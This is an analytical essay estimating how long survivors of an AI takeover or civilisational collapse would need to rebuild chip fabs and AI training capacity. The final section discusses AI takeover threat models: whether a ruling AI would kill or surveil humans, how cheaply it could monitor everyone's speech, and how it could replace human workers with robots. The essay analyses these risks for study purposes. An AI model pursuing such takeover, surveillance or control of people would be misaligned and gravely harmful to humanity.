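In another way, the cases make repair look too hard, because Renesas needed its full output back, whereas survivors need only a small supply of wafers. The 2021 fire damaged three of Naka's seven copper-plating machines. The other four could have supported up to 57% of the old output without replacements, provided the line had at least one working machine for each of the other steps.

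### Making one fab out of several

Survivors without suppliers could take machines from other ruined fabs. Suppose a fab uses k types of machine and has n of each, and a disaster destroys each machine with probability q. The chance that at least one of every type survives is

P = (1 − qⁿ)ᵏ

If a fab has four machines of each of 60 types and a disaster destroys half of all machines, the fab has only a 2% chance of still having at least one of each type. Three such fabs together have a 98% chance. If the disaster destroyed 90% of machines, survivors would need to search about 15 fabs for a 90% chance of finding a complete set.

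The formula assumes that machines fail independently, but a fire or flood tends to destroy everything in a building. It also counts every working machine as usable, though engineers have to adjust each one to the others and to the wafers it receives. Even so, pooling equipment should help a great deal, and survivors would need very little of it. Making 43,000 of the imaginary 28 nm training chips, enough to match 1,000 H100s, takes about 1,230 wafers. If each wafer needs 20 exposures on an immersion machine (a DUV machine with water between lens and wafer), making 1,000 wafers a month takes 20,000 exposures a month. ASML's best immersion machine could do those in under three days, and a worn one running at a tenth of the speed could do them in 25.

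Such machines are also fairly common and durable. ASML delivers about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. *China DUV Risks For ASML*, from the investor newsletter helioscapitalpartner, puts the working life of ASML's machines at 15 to 20 years. That isn't strong evidence, and it describes machines that ASML's own engineers maintain. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs already use independent technicians and parts from unofficial dealers to rebuild older ASML machines.

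Even a repaired production line can't print chips without some kind of photoresist, which may be harder to find than machines. Manufacturers typically guarantee photoresist for about a year or less, so a stockpile would soon go bad. China has a huge chemical industry, but domestic producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist it uses for DUV lithography, according to the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Survivors could, however, accept lower-quality photoresist than a commercial fab would.

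### Building on an empty site

If no building is worth repairing, survivors would have to build a new fab. John VerWey of Georgetown University found that fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took about 680 days on average from the start of construction to the start of production. Many were built by companies that had already built several, in places with experienced contractors. Construction times have varied more for recent projects in places with less recent experience.

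| Fab | Construction began | Planned start of production | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (4 nm) | 2021 | 2024 | TSMC postponed it to 2025, then started in late 2024 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, Japan (12–28 nm) | April 2022 | End of 2024 | Started in December 2024 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan (2 nm) | September 2023 | Pilot line in April 2025, volume in 2027 | Pilot line started on time |
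| Intel, Ohio | September 2022 | 2025 | In early 2025, Intel postponed it to 2030 or 2031 |
| Intel, Magdeburg, Germany | Never | 2027 | Intel cancelled it in July 2025 |

TSMC blamed the Arizona delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. In Kumamoto, builders worked around the clock, and the company finished its fab in two years and eight months. Japan had not made logic chips this advanced before, although it had a strong industry in materials and equipment. Intel's delays are weak evidence of how hard fabs are to build, because the company was short of money and customers.

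Rapidus is perhaps the most encouraging of these cases for survivors. The company was a year old when construction began, and it had working 2 nm transistors within two years. But IBM had already developed the process and trained Rapidus's engineers in New York, and ASML supplied and installed an EUV machine. All of the successful projects in the table had that kind of support. Their timelines show how long construction and installation take when everything needed is for sale, so survivors would need at least that long.

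### China's attempt to replace ASML

China is an example of chipmaking with plenty of money but without access to the best machines. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a customer in China, and export controls have gradually restricted the better DUV machines as well.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, and people close to the project told Reuters that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. They used parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, because the team made it much larger to get more power. It could generate EUV light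 but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The laboratory's way of learning would suit survivors. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together, while a camera over each desk records every step. Anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. Working this way can recover some unwritten skill from the machines, although former ASML staff were there to help. The method has worked less well for the optics, where the team has struggled to match Zeiss.

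China has made more progress with immersion DUV. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making these machines. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five to fabs for testing by 30 July, but the Reuters story described delivery as still planned for later in the year.

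This took China between four and 24 years, depending on whether the count starts with the founding of Yuliangsheng in 2022 or of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in 2002. Aishengna absorbed engineers from both companies. SMEE's explicit aim was to make DUV machines, and it had years of state support, but fabs hardly ever bought the ones it made. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls later gave fabs a reason to try Chinese machines.

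Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components of the new machines come from Japan, and that late deliveries limited production in 2026 to about five machines. SMEE now says that over 90% of the key components in its machines for making chips on wafers are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Some of SMEE's machines are simpler than Aishengna's, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict. The remaining components can still stop production if they include a lens or laser that nobody in China can make.

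China has been much slower to replace foreign lithography machines than other foreign chipmaking equipment. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of the etching and film deposition equipment bought by the country's fabs, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older processes and packaging. Survivors who had to rebuild a whole supply chain should likewise expect to have usable etchers years before usable lithography machines.

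### Forecasting from ASML's own history

In June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimated when China would catch up. It forecasts large-scale commercial production, because ASML had EUV machines that could make light or a few test chips more than a decade before anyone sold chips made with them. The DUV milestone is large-scale use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips by repeated exposure, and the EUV milestone is large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines for chips of 5 nm or better.

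The method takes the time the original developers needed and adds it to a comparable starting point in China. One version compares whole industries. DUV took 30 years to go from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm chips in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The other compares machines. The AI Futures Project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm production eight years after that, and TSMC was using immersion machines for commercial 7 nm chips after 11 years. Adding 8 to 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

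| Milestone | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | 2002 + 30 = 2032, or 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2025 + 8 = 2033, or 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 2015 + 23 = 2038, or 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2025 + 12 = 2037, or 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

These estimates are starting points that a forecaster should adjust. China might be faster than ASML because it knows which approaches worked. ASML first tried making EUV light from xenon, and China can go straight to tin. It can also recruit ASML's staff, steal secrets, study old machines and use AI to write software and run simulations. But China's suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when they began work on EUV, and a delay in a single component can hold up the whole machine. The estimates are also based on ASML alone, because no other company has succeeded. If ASML was unusually slow or unusually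 lucky, the dates in the table will be all too late or all too early.

This forecast was barely a month old when the July news came out, and it had already taken account of a 28 nm prototype under test and of reports that mass production might begin as early as 2027. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecast, but the forecast doesn't say that China would have no immersion machines until the 2030s. Five machines for testing are less than 4% of what ASML delivers in a year, and Aishengna has not published figures for their speed or how accurately they align one layer with the next. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said in July that volume production depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

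The news justifies a small change. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to match one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine reached that level in 2026, the same method gives 2032 (2026 + 6) for a machine capable of 7 nm and 2035 (2026 + 9) for commercial production, both one year earlier than before. A bigger revision would be justified if all 20 machines were delivered in 2027 and fabs used them regularly.

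Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. In September 2026 they predicted that China would produce immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, but would not have a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. They compared patents on light sources and lasers and placed China roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. The same interval would take China to about 2041. UBS's date for DUV may be earlier partly because making immersion machines in volume is easier than using them to make 7 nm chips. Patents are weak evidence that a machine runs reliably, and Chinese institutions have incentives to file a lot of them.

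Reports from the autumn fit the slower EUV forecasts. In September, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) noted that the Shenzhen machine had still not made a working chip. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The sources in ASML's production machines have an output of about 600 watts. Langdao Silex expects to take three to five years to commercialize its source, and it would then still need the rest of the machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean experts who think that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to relax its export controls and to attract funding at home.

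### What China's experience means for survivors

China has advantages that survivors would lack: a working economy, thousands of engineers on the EUV project alone, Japanese components, and about $44 billion of spending on fab equipment in 2026. If it needs until the 2030s to replace immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale, a damaged society that had to make its own lenses and lasers would presumably need longer.

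But China's task is harder than the survivors' would be. Its fabs have to compete with TSMC, so slow or unreliable machines are nearly useless to them, and they need dozens of machines a year. Survivors would need only one or two that can print 28 nm chips, even slowly. Aishengna's machines might already be good enough for that. Survivors could also use any ASML machine they found, because export controls would no longer apply.

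SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses imported DUV machines to make an advanced phone processor, the Kirin 9030, without EUV. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that the same process would give poor yields for AI chips, which are much larger. The yield problem would be less severe for the smaller 28 nm training chips.

### Time ranges for aftermaths A and B

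The estimates below are for the first few tens of thousands of 28 nm training chips, enough to match about 1,000 H100s. They assume that survivors have a chip design or can finish one during the repairs. They are guesses based on the cases above, and the longer ones are the least certain.

In aftermath A, industry is intact and the ruling AI controls it. If the AI let people use a working fab, making chips would take little more than the three months a wafer needs to pass through, plus a few weeks to finish the batch. A new fab would take two and a half to five years, based on the fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona with some allowance for delay. These figures assume that people still know how to run fabs. If the AI had run them alone for a generation, training would take longest, because a senior engineer needs five to ten years with a teacher.

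Aftermath B, in which industry is partly in ruins and most people are alive, covers a wider range of damage. A lightly damaged fab that still has its staff and some of its suppliers might restart in 6 to 18 months, up to several times as long as the Naka fab took in 2011.

Assembling one production line from several ruined fabs would probably take three to eight years. This estimate allows six months to a year to survey the ruins and restore power, one to three years to move and repair machines, one to two years to get the process working, and three to six months to make the wafers. The upper end also includes a year's delay from shortages of photoresist or other materials.

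Without a usable immersion machine or enough parts to rebuild one, the range is more like 10 to 25 years. Yuliangsheng went from founding to production in four years, but it started with foreign parts and experienced people, so its timeline is much too short to use as a guide. SMEE was founded 24 years ago, but fabs had little interest in its machines for long periods, so 24 years is a reasonable upper end for a determined effort, though not a firm limit.

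| Situation | Main assumptions | Time to the first useful batch |
|---|---|---|
| A, working fab | The ruling AI permits it; staff are in practice | 4–6 months |
| A, new fab | The AI permits it; suppliers sell machines and materials | 2.5–5 years |
| A, nobody has run a fab for a generation | The AI permits it; machines are intact | 5–12 years |
| B, light damage | Staff and some suppliers survive; power returns quickly | 6–18 months |
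| B, one line from several fabs | At least one immersion machine works; a team of 1,000 or more | 3–8 years |
| B, no usable immersion machine | Skilled optics and laser workers survive | 10–25 years |

None of the estimates includes EUV, which 28 nm chips don't need. Even with the world's best suppliers, the chip industry took 23 years to get from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm chips. So survivors of aftermath B who tried to copy EUV from scratch might well need 30 years or more.

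The existing accelerators could cover most of these gaps. Even if survivors lost 9% of them a year, about half would remain usable after eight years, when the slower of the salvaged lines would produce its first chips. After 25 years only about a tenth would still work, so a group without an immersion machine would depend heavily on stored spares.

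## How long recovery takes after a deeper collapse

Aftermath C leaves few people alive and no industry. Aftermath D, in which the ruling AI has failed, can look the same, but if factories are still standing, the estimates for B are a better guide. Without factories, survivors would first have to feed themselves and then rebuild an industrial economy big enough to include chipmaking.

### Whether the survivors would last

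In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse of civilisation would cause extinction within about a generation. She thought this fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died, leaving 800,000 survivors among ruins in a temporarily colder climate. Leftover food and goods would sustain them for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish. She thought extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

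Even a small number of survivors could avoid extinction because they would live in scattered groups. If each of n groups has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is qⁿ. With 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, even a 99% chance of each group dying out gives only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but Luisa Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out. A single surviving group could be enough to restore the species. Rodriguez puts the smallest population with adequate genetic diversity at 100 to 1,000 people, and *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports that as few as 300 might be enough.

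The calculation fails if one cause threatens every group at once. Rodriguez was considering pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but a ruling AI that was trying to kill people could reach groups that a local drought would spare. Her optimism therefore applies better to D than to C.

### Three stages from foraging to industry

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) divides the path from foraging to modern industry into three stages and uses history to estimate how long each would take.

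| Stage | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to farming | 2,000 years, perhaps 500 | Radiocarbon dates; early farming in the Near East |
| Farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Records of 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 |

For the first stage, Jehn uses a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, who treated the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of population over the past 30,000 years. Most population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. But a farming or foraging population can recover its numbers without inventing anything. A review by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder provides more direct evidence. It found that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to get from early attempts at agriculture to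 established farming. They had to domesticate their crops and animals, which survivors would need to do only if they lost the existing ones.

The second stage has the best data. Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, used Seshat, a database that describes past societies at 100-year intervals. Its researchers had combined nine measures, covering such things as the size of a society, its layers of government, its writing and its money, into one score for complexity. Wand and Hoyer lined up the regions by the century in which each first passed a threshold score, and fitted a single S-shaped curve to all of them:

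complexity at time t = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

Here b is the low plateau where societies start, a + b is the high plateau they approach, c is the steepness of the climb and d is its midpoint. The climb from one plateau to the other took about 2,500 years. A looser definition of the plateaus raises the estimate to 4,000 years, and timing each region separately gives a median of 2,100.

These figures describe only regions that succeeded. Wand and Hoyer started with 35 regions and dropped the 12 that never passed the threshold, including all those in Oceania and Australia. The dropped regions had only about six centuries of data on average, so some may have needed more time. None of the others completed the climb within a single stretch without a major change of institutions, and these stretches lasted about 500 years on average. Regions rarely made the climb alone, since conquerors and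 neighbours often brought in new developments. After a worldwide collapse there might be no advanced neighbours, although survivors could learn some of the same things from old books.

Jehn estimates the length of the third stage from the share of people who work in farming. That share was typically 50–80% before industrialisation and began to fall around 1500, which gives 500 years to reach the level of today's richest countries. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by borrowing technology from other countries. Jehn prefers the longer figure because survivors would have nobody to borrow from. With manuals and abandoned machines to copy, they might well take less than 500 years, but they couldn't match China's pace, because China could also buy equipment and hire foreign experts.

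The three stages add up to about 5,000 years, and Jehn's simulation gives a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He warns that these figures assume favourable conditions at every stage. Modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, but farming appeared only near the end of that time, perhaps because it needs a warm and stable climate. He expects survivors to regain pre-industrial complexity within a few thousand years if the planet is in reasonable shape, but is unsure whether they would get further.

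### How much an inheritance speeds things up

Jehn's total is for people who start with almost nothing. Rodriguez tried to estimate the effect of what survivors would inherit in a second study, a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted more than two years later. She assumed that people would recover farming within years if the climate allowed it, and treated the industrial revolution as an event that happens at random after an average wait of τ years:

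P(industry within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Farming existed for about 10,000 years before Britain industrialised. If that was also the average wait, 90% of possible histories would have an industrial revolution between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. On the pessimistic assumption that only 10% of histories would have industrialised as early as Britain did, the average wait is about 90,000 years.

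She then guessed how much faster or slower survivors would be than their ancestors.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

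Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Her best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without institutions, the remaining factors together multiply the speed of recovery by between 0.5 and 9, and her best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. A factor of 2 seems low for books, though, because people who can read how a generator works don't have to wait for the circumstances that led somebody to invent it.

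Rodriguez also estimated the risk that a natural disaster would drive humans extinct before they recovered. She put it at 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which gives survivors a 97–99.99% chance of lasting long enough to recover. Her estimate leaves out dangers that people create, and a few scattered bands would be easier to wipe out than the larger populations of the past.

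When she posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had also become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that warming would damage farming less in temperate regions than in the tropics and would free frozen land further north (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022). That partly answers the worry, but he also relies on rich countries adapting, and there would be no rich countries left by then.

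One reader who replied to Rodriguez thought her timescales were too long and expected most collapsed societies to regain twentieth-century technology within ten years. That reader assumed billions of people would survive, which is closer to B than to C.

### Whether industry could start twice

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once, so we have little evidence of how easily it would happen again. Some historians think that Rome or Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the 12th century, came close to industrialising but were unlucky. Others argue that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. The single case is weaker evidence of rarity than it seems, because Britain's methods spread before any other country had time to industrialise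 separately.

Survivors would also have to industrialise without the most accessible fossil fuels, which people have already used up. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) considers whether a society could do this. His answer, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks the best chance is a fairly small population that burns wood for heat and gets its electricity from renewable sources.

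Without fossil fuels, heat is harder to supply than electricity. Dams and windmills can drive motors, but smelting ore and making glass or cement take very high temperatures. In a passage reprinted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell says that it would be hard to match a blast furnace with mirrors that focus sunlight, so people would have to burn fuel. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, highlights Dartnell's example of Brazil, where ironworks fire blast furnaces with charcoal.

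The population would have to be small because making iron with charcoal requires a lot of woodland. A tonne of iron takes about a tonne of charcoal, which is made from about five tonnes of dry wood, roughly what a hectare of managed temperate woodland grows in a year. A million people using 100 kilograms of new iron each per year would need about 1,000 square kilometres of woodland, a square about 32 kilometres on each side. Making all the new iron the world uses today would take about 14 million square kilometres, equal to about a third of the world's forests.

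Scrap would reduce the need for charcoal. Cities and landfills hold vast amounts of refined metal, and an electric furnace can melt a tonne of scrap steel with about 500 kilowatt-hours. The 1.4-megawatt hydro plant that could run 1,000 accelerators could instead melt nearly 25,000 tonnes a year. Salvaged parts can also replace decades of development. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but one good screw from an old lathe can be used to cut many more.

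Coal hasn't run out either. According to Rodriguez, one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could dig there without advanced equipment, but most of them would live on other continents. MacAskill is concerned enough about depletion that he has suggested buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, an idea that *Should we buy coal mines?* examines. In a 2022 post he called Dartnell's essay the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of, so both sides of this dispute rest on very little research.

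A reader of Jehn's essay made a stronger objection, that fossil fuels drove industrialisation and a society without them could never industrialise again. They pointed out that modern food production uses about 13 calories of fossil energy for each calorie of food. Survivors might therefore be unable to restore today's farming, but they wouldn't need to. Rodriguez estimates that with crop rotation, fertiliser made from manure and bones, and horse-drawn tools, one farm worker could support five other people. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) argues that people could potentially redevelop anything they have developed once, though it concedes in a footnote that depleted resources might hinder them.

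Scarce fuel therefore seems more likely to make a second industrial economy small and slow than to prevent it. This is fairly hopeful for chipmaking, since fabs run on electricity and the furnaces that turn quartz into silicon can use charcoal.

It is less certain that survivors would have the knowledge to rebuild. Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make the material. Long Now also describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, including iron he smelted himself, and ended up with one that worked for 30 seconds.

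### A model of repeated collapse

Survivors who rebuilt an industrial society could lose it again. Blanco and colleagues simulate this over 1,000 years, one year at a time. A civilisation has a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. In each active year,

T rises by r, and R falls by δ

where r is the growth rate and δ is the rate at which people use up resources. The civilisation collapses when R reaches zero, or earlier if a disaster strikes, which has a probability h each year. T then drops to a fraction c_f of its former level. After the recovery delay, the civilisation restarts with a share of its original resources, set by the recovery fraction.

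Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures 200 times each. Their main result is the duty cycle, the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation has any resources left. The average duty cycle ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the ten futures.

The future called Living with the Land has the lowest duty cycle. Its civilisation starts with a stock of 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After 100 inactive years, it restarts with a tenth of the original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. Six of these cycles fit into the remaining time, so the civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, a duty cycle of 0.38. With a recovery fraction of 0.35 instead of 0.10, each restart would last 84 years and the duty cycle would rise to 0.58.

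All of these inputs are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates from an earlier set of imagined futures and chose the other values to fit each story. They say the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". For example, they assumed that a dictatorship recovers faster than an oligarchy. The 200 runs of each future vary most of the inputs by only about 5%, so similar results across runs don't mean the inputs are right.

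The model also can't show whether a collapse is permanent, because every civilisation in it recovers after a delay. The longest delay in the model is 100 years. If Jehn's figure of 5,000 years were right for a deep collapse, the first such collapse would leave the civilisation inactive for the rest of the simulation.

### From three million people to a chip

The timeline below starts with three million survivors who have settled into farming by year 10. It assumes that no ruling AI interferes, that enough books survive, and that the population then grows by 1% a year, slightly faster than the world's population in the mid-2020s. The time to grow from N₀ people to N is

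t = ln(N / N₀) / g

where g is the yearly growth rate. The first simple chips would have features of 1 to 10 micrometres and could control machines. The chips in the last row could train a useful AI model.

| Step | Years after the collapse | People alive | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure farming | 1–10 | 3 million | Knowledge, seeds and weather |
| Forges, small hydro plants and radio, mostly from salvage | 10–60 | 3–5 million | Knowledge |
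| Steel, glass, acids, machine tools and long-distance trade | 60–200 | 5–20 million | Population, with help from knowledge |
| First simple chips | 200–230 | 20–27 million | Population and practice |
| First 28 nm chips | 360–400 | 100–150 million | Population and practice |

Survivors' existing knowledge would save the most time at the start of recovery. If deaths were random, three million survivors would include perhaps 375,000 to 750,000 subsistence farmers, because there are one to two billion of them today. They could teach the others in a few years the farming skills that people in the Near East took 2,000 years to develop. Books could also save much of the 500 years that Jehn allows for industrialisation, but they can't replace the thousands of specialists a chip industry needs, or the farmers, miners and teachers who support them.

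The population thresholds, 20 million for simple chips and 100 million for 28 nm, are guesses. The 20 million figure can be compared with East Germany, which had about 16 million people and made a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, though only after enormous spending and with some smuggled Western equipment. The 100 million figure may be too low, since no country has yet made 28 nm chips entirely alone. If 28 nm chips required 500 million people, the first would arrive after about year 520.

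Population growth matters even more. At 2% a year, the world's rate in the late 1960s, survivors would reach 100 million by about year 185. At 0.1%, which is fast for a pre-industrial farming society, it would take until about year 3,500. Clean water, soap and a drink of sugar, salt and water for diarrhoea could make the faster rate possible because they save so many children, but people would also have to want large families.

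Salvaged accelerators would have failed long before anyone made the first new chip. On the ageing curve used earlier, with a typical life of 15 years, the last of 40 million accelerators in constant use would fail in about year 39. Spares in dry storage might last some decades longer if somebody had renewed their start-up code. At the lowest failure rate on record, 0.8% a year, a fifth of the accelerators would still work in year 200, but that rate was measured on nearly new machines.

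Stored weights would probably become unreadable at about the same time. Hard disks and tapes last a few decades at best, and nobody could make new ones to copy the weights to. Unless someone had put a model on film or glass, survivors would have no readable weights after about year 50 and no AI for roughly the next three centuries. While a model still ran, they would benefit from having it explain chipmaking and printing the answers on durable paper. About a dozen generations would then have to preserve and reprint texts that they couldn't yet use.

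The first people to make AI chips again would have to train a model from scratch on very little text. A million surviving books of 100,000 words each would come to about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the web text dataset FineWeb.

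## Rebuilding while the AI is still in power

The recovery times given so far assume that the ruling AI has failed, allows the work or ignores it. An AI still in power has a clear reason to interfere, because a rival AI is one of the few things survivors could build that might threaten it. The ruling AI could kill survivors, monitor them, or stay so far ahead of them in capability that it wouldn't need to do either.

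### Killing people or watching them

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, expects the first response. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left alone. They might have no chance against the first by themselves, but the second could be a real problem for it. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to secure everything it owns against whatever they built next. He also thinks monitoring people would be harder than killing them, because the monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people tried to subvert it. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and this is his second reason for it to kill them, after the energy and materials it would gain.

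Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares should quantify these costs. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. With both costs this small, the slightest preference for or against keeping people alive would decide whether the AI did so.

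Another commenter in the thread made the same point about surveillance, saying the AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which could also look after people's homes and control the local machinery. The commenter argued that the guards would use little energy compared with what people get from food, because they would only be more copies of the AIs and robots that the ruling AI used everywhere else.

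Soares did not offer a competing estimate. He said he hadn't thought much about the subject and gave a low probability to people surviving but being confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He also doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, since one of them might quickly gain a decisive advantage. That belief weakens his argument about rivals, because an AI that pulls ahead quickly is less threatened by anything people build.

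### How strong the AI is just after a takeover

Christiano and the other commenter are both describing a very rich AI. People today use about 20 terawatts of power from all sources, and a trillionth of that is 20 watts. A human brain uses about the same amount, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. So an AI that had just inherited today's economy could run only one guard on a trillionth of its power, even if it could build guards as efficient as brains.

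Suppose it wanted three guards for each of 8 billion people.

| | Each guard runs on one H100 | Each guard is as efficient as a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Power per guard | 1.4 kW, with cooling | 20 W |
| Power for 24 billion guards | 34 TW | 0.48 TW |
| Share of the world's present energy use | 170% | 2.4% |
| Share of the Sun's output at which this is a trillionth of the AI's power | 9% | 0.13% |

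The body uses about 100 watts, so three brain-like guards would use less energy than a person gets from food. But with 2026 accelerators, the AI would need 600 times the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that exist. If its stock doubled every year, it would take nine years to have enough chips for the guards alone. The claim that guards would take few resources therefore holds for an AI that has spread through the solar system or invented much better hardware, but not for one in its first years of power.

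However, Soares seems to overestimate the resources needed to watch people, because an AI could learn a great deal without assigning a guard to everyone. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would have to process 1.9 billion tokens a second to read everything 8 billion people said. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 360,000 H100s, under 1% of the world's stock. The AI would still need microphones nearly everywhere, and it would miss whatever people wrote by hand or kept to themselves.

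Somebody would also have to act on the reports. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 people, and many more informants. It knew a lot about the opposition in 1989 but couldn't save the government, partly because officials were no longer willing to use force. An AI with an army of robots wouldn't have that problem, but one that relied on human police might.

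Christiano accepts that a weak AI is more likely than a powerful one to kill many people, either to carry out threats during a takeover or because it couldn't otherwise be sure that they were harmless. He and Soares therefore disagree mainly about an AI that has already become powerful.

### An AI that needs its subjects

A weak AI also has a strong reason to keep people alive, because they run the machines it depends on. AI Impacts argues that the AI's computers need electricity from a grid that people operate and repair with parts that other people make. The AI also needs new chips as the old ones fail. If everyone suddenly died, the AI would probably stop running soon afterwards.

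The AI might work out how to do all of these jobs itself, but AI Impacts points out that it couldn't be confident of this without practice, and its future would depend on it. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would have to learn each job. Practising before a takeover would be risky, because people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to achieve them. An AI without such goals might not care about survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

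One reader complained that this argument never considers the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions, such as robots. Once an AI has won, it no longer has to practice in secret, so it could train robots beside human workers until the robots could replace them. It could also copy a skill from one robot to every other robot of the same kind, whereas each new engineer takes years to train. A new fab takes two and a half to five years to build, even when suppliers and experienced staff are available. A reasonable guess is that an AI starting with today's industry would need 5 to 15 years to run a chip supply chain without people.

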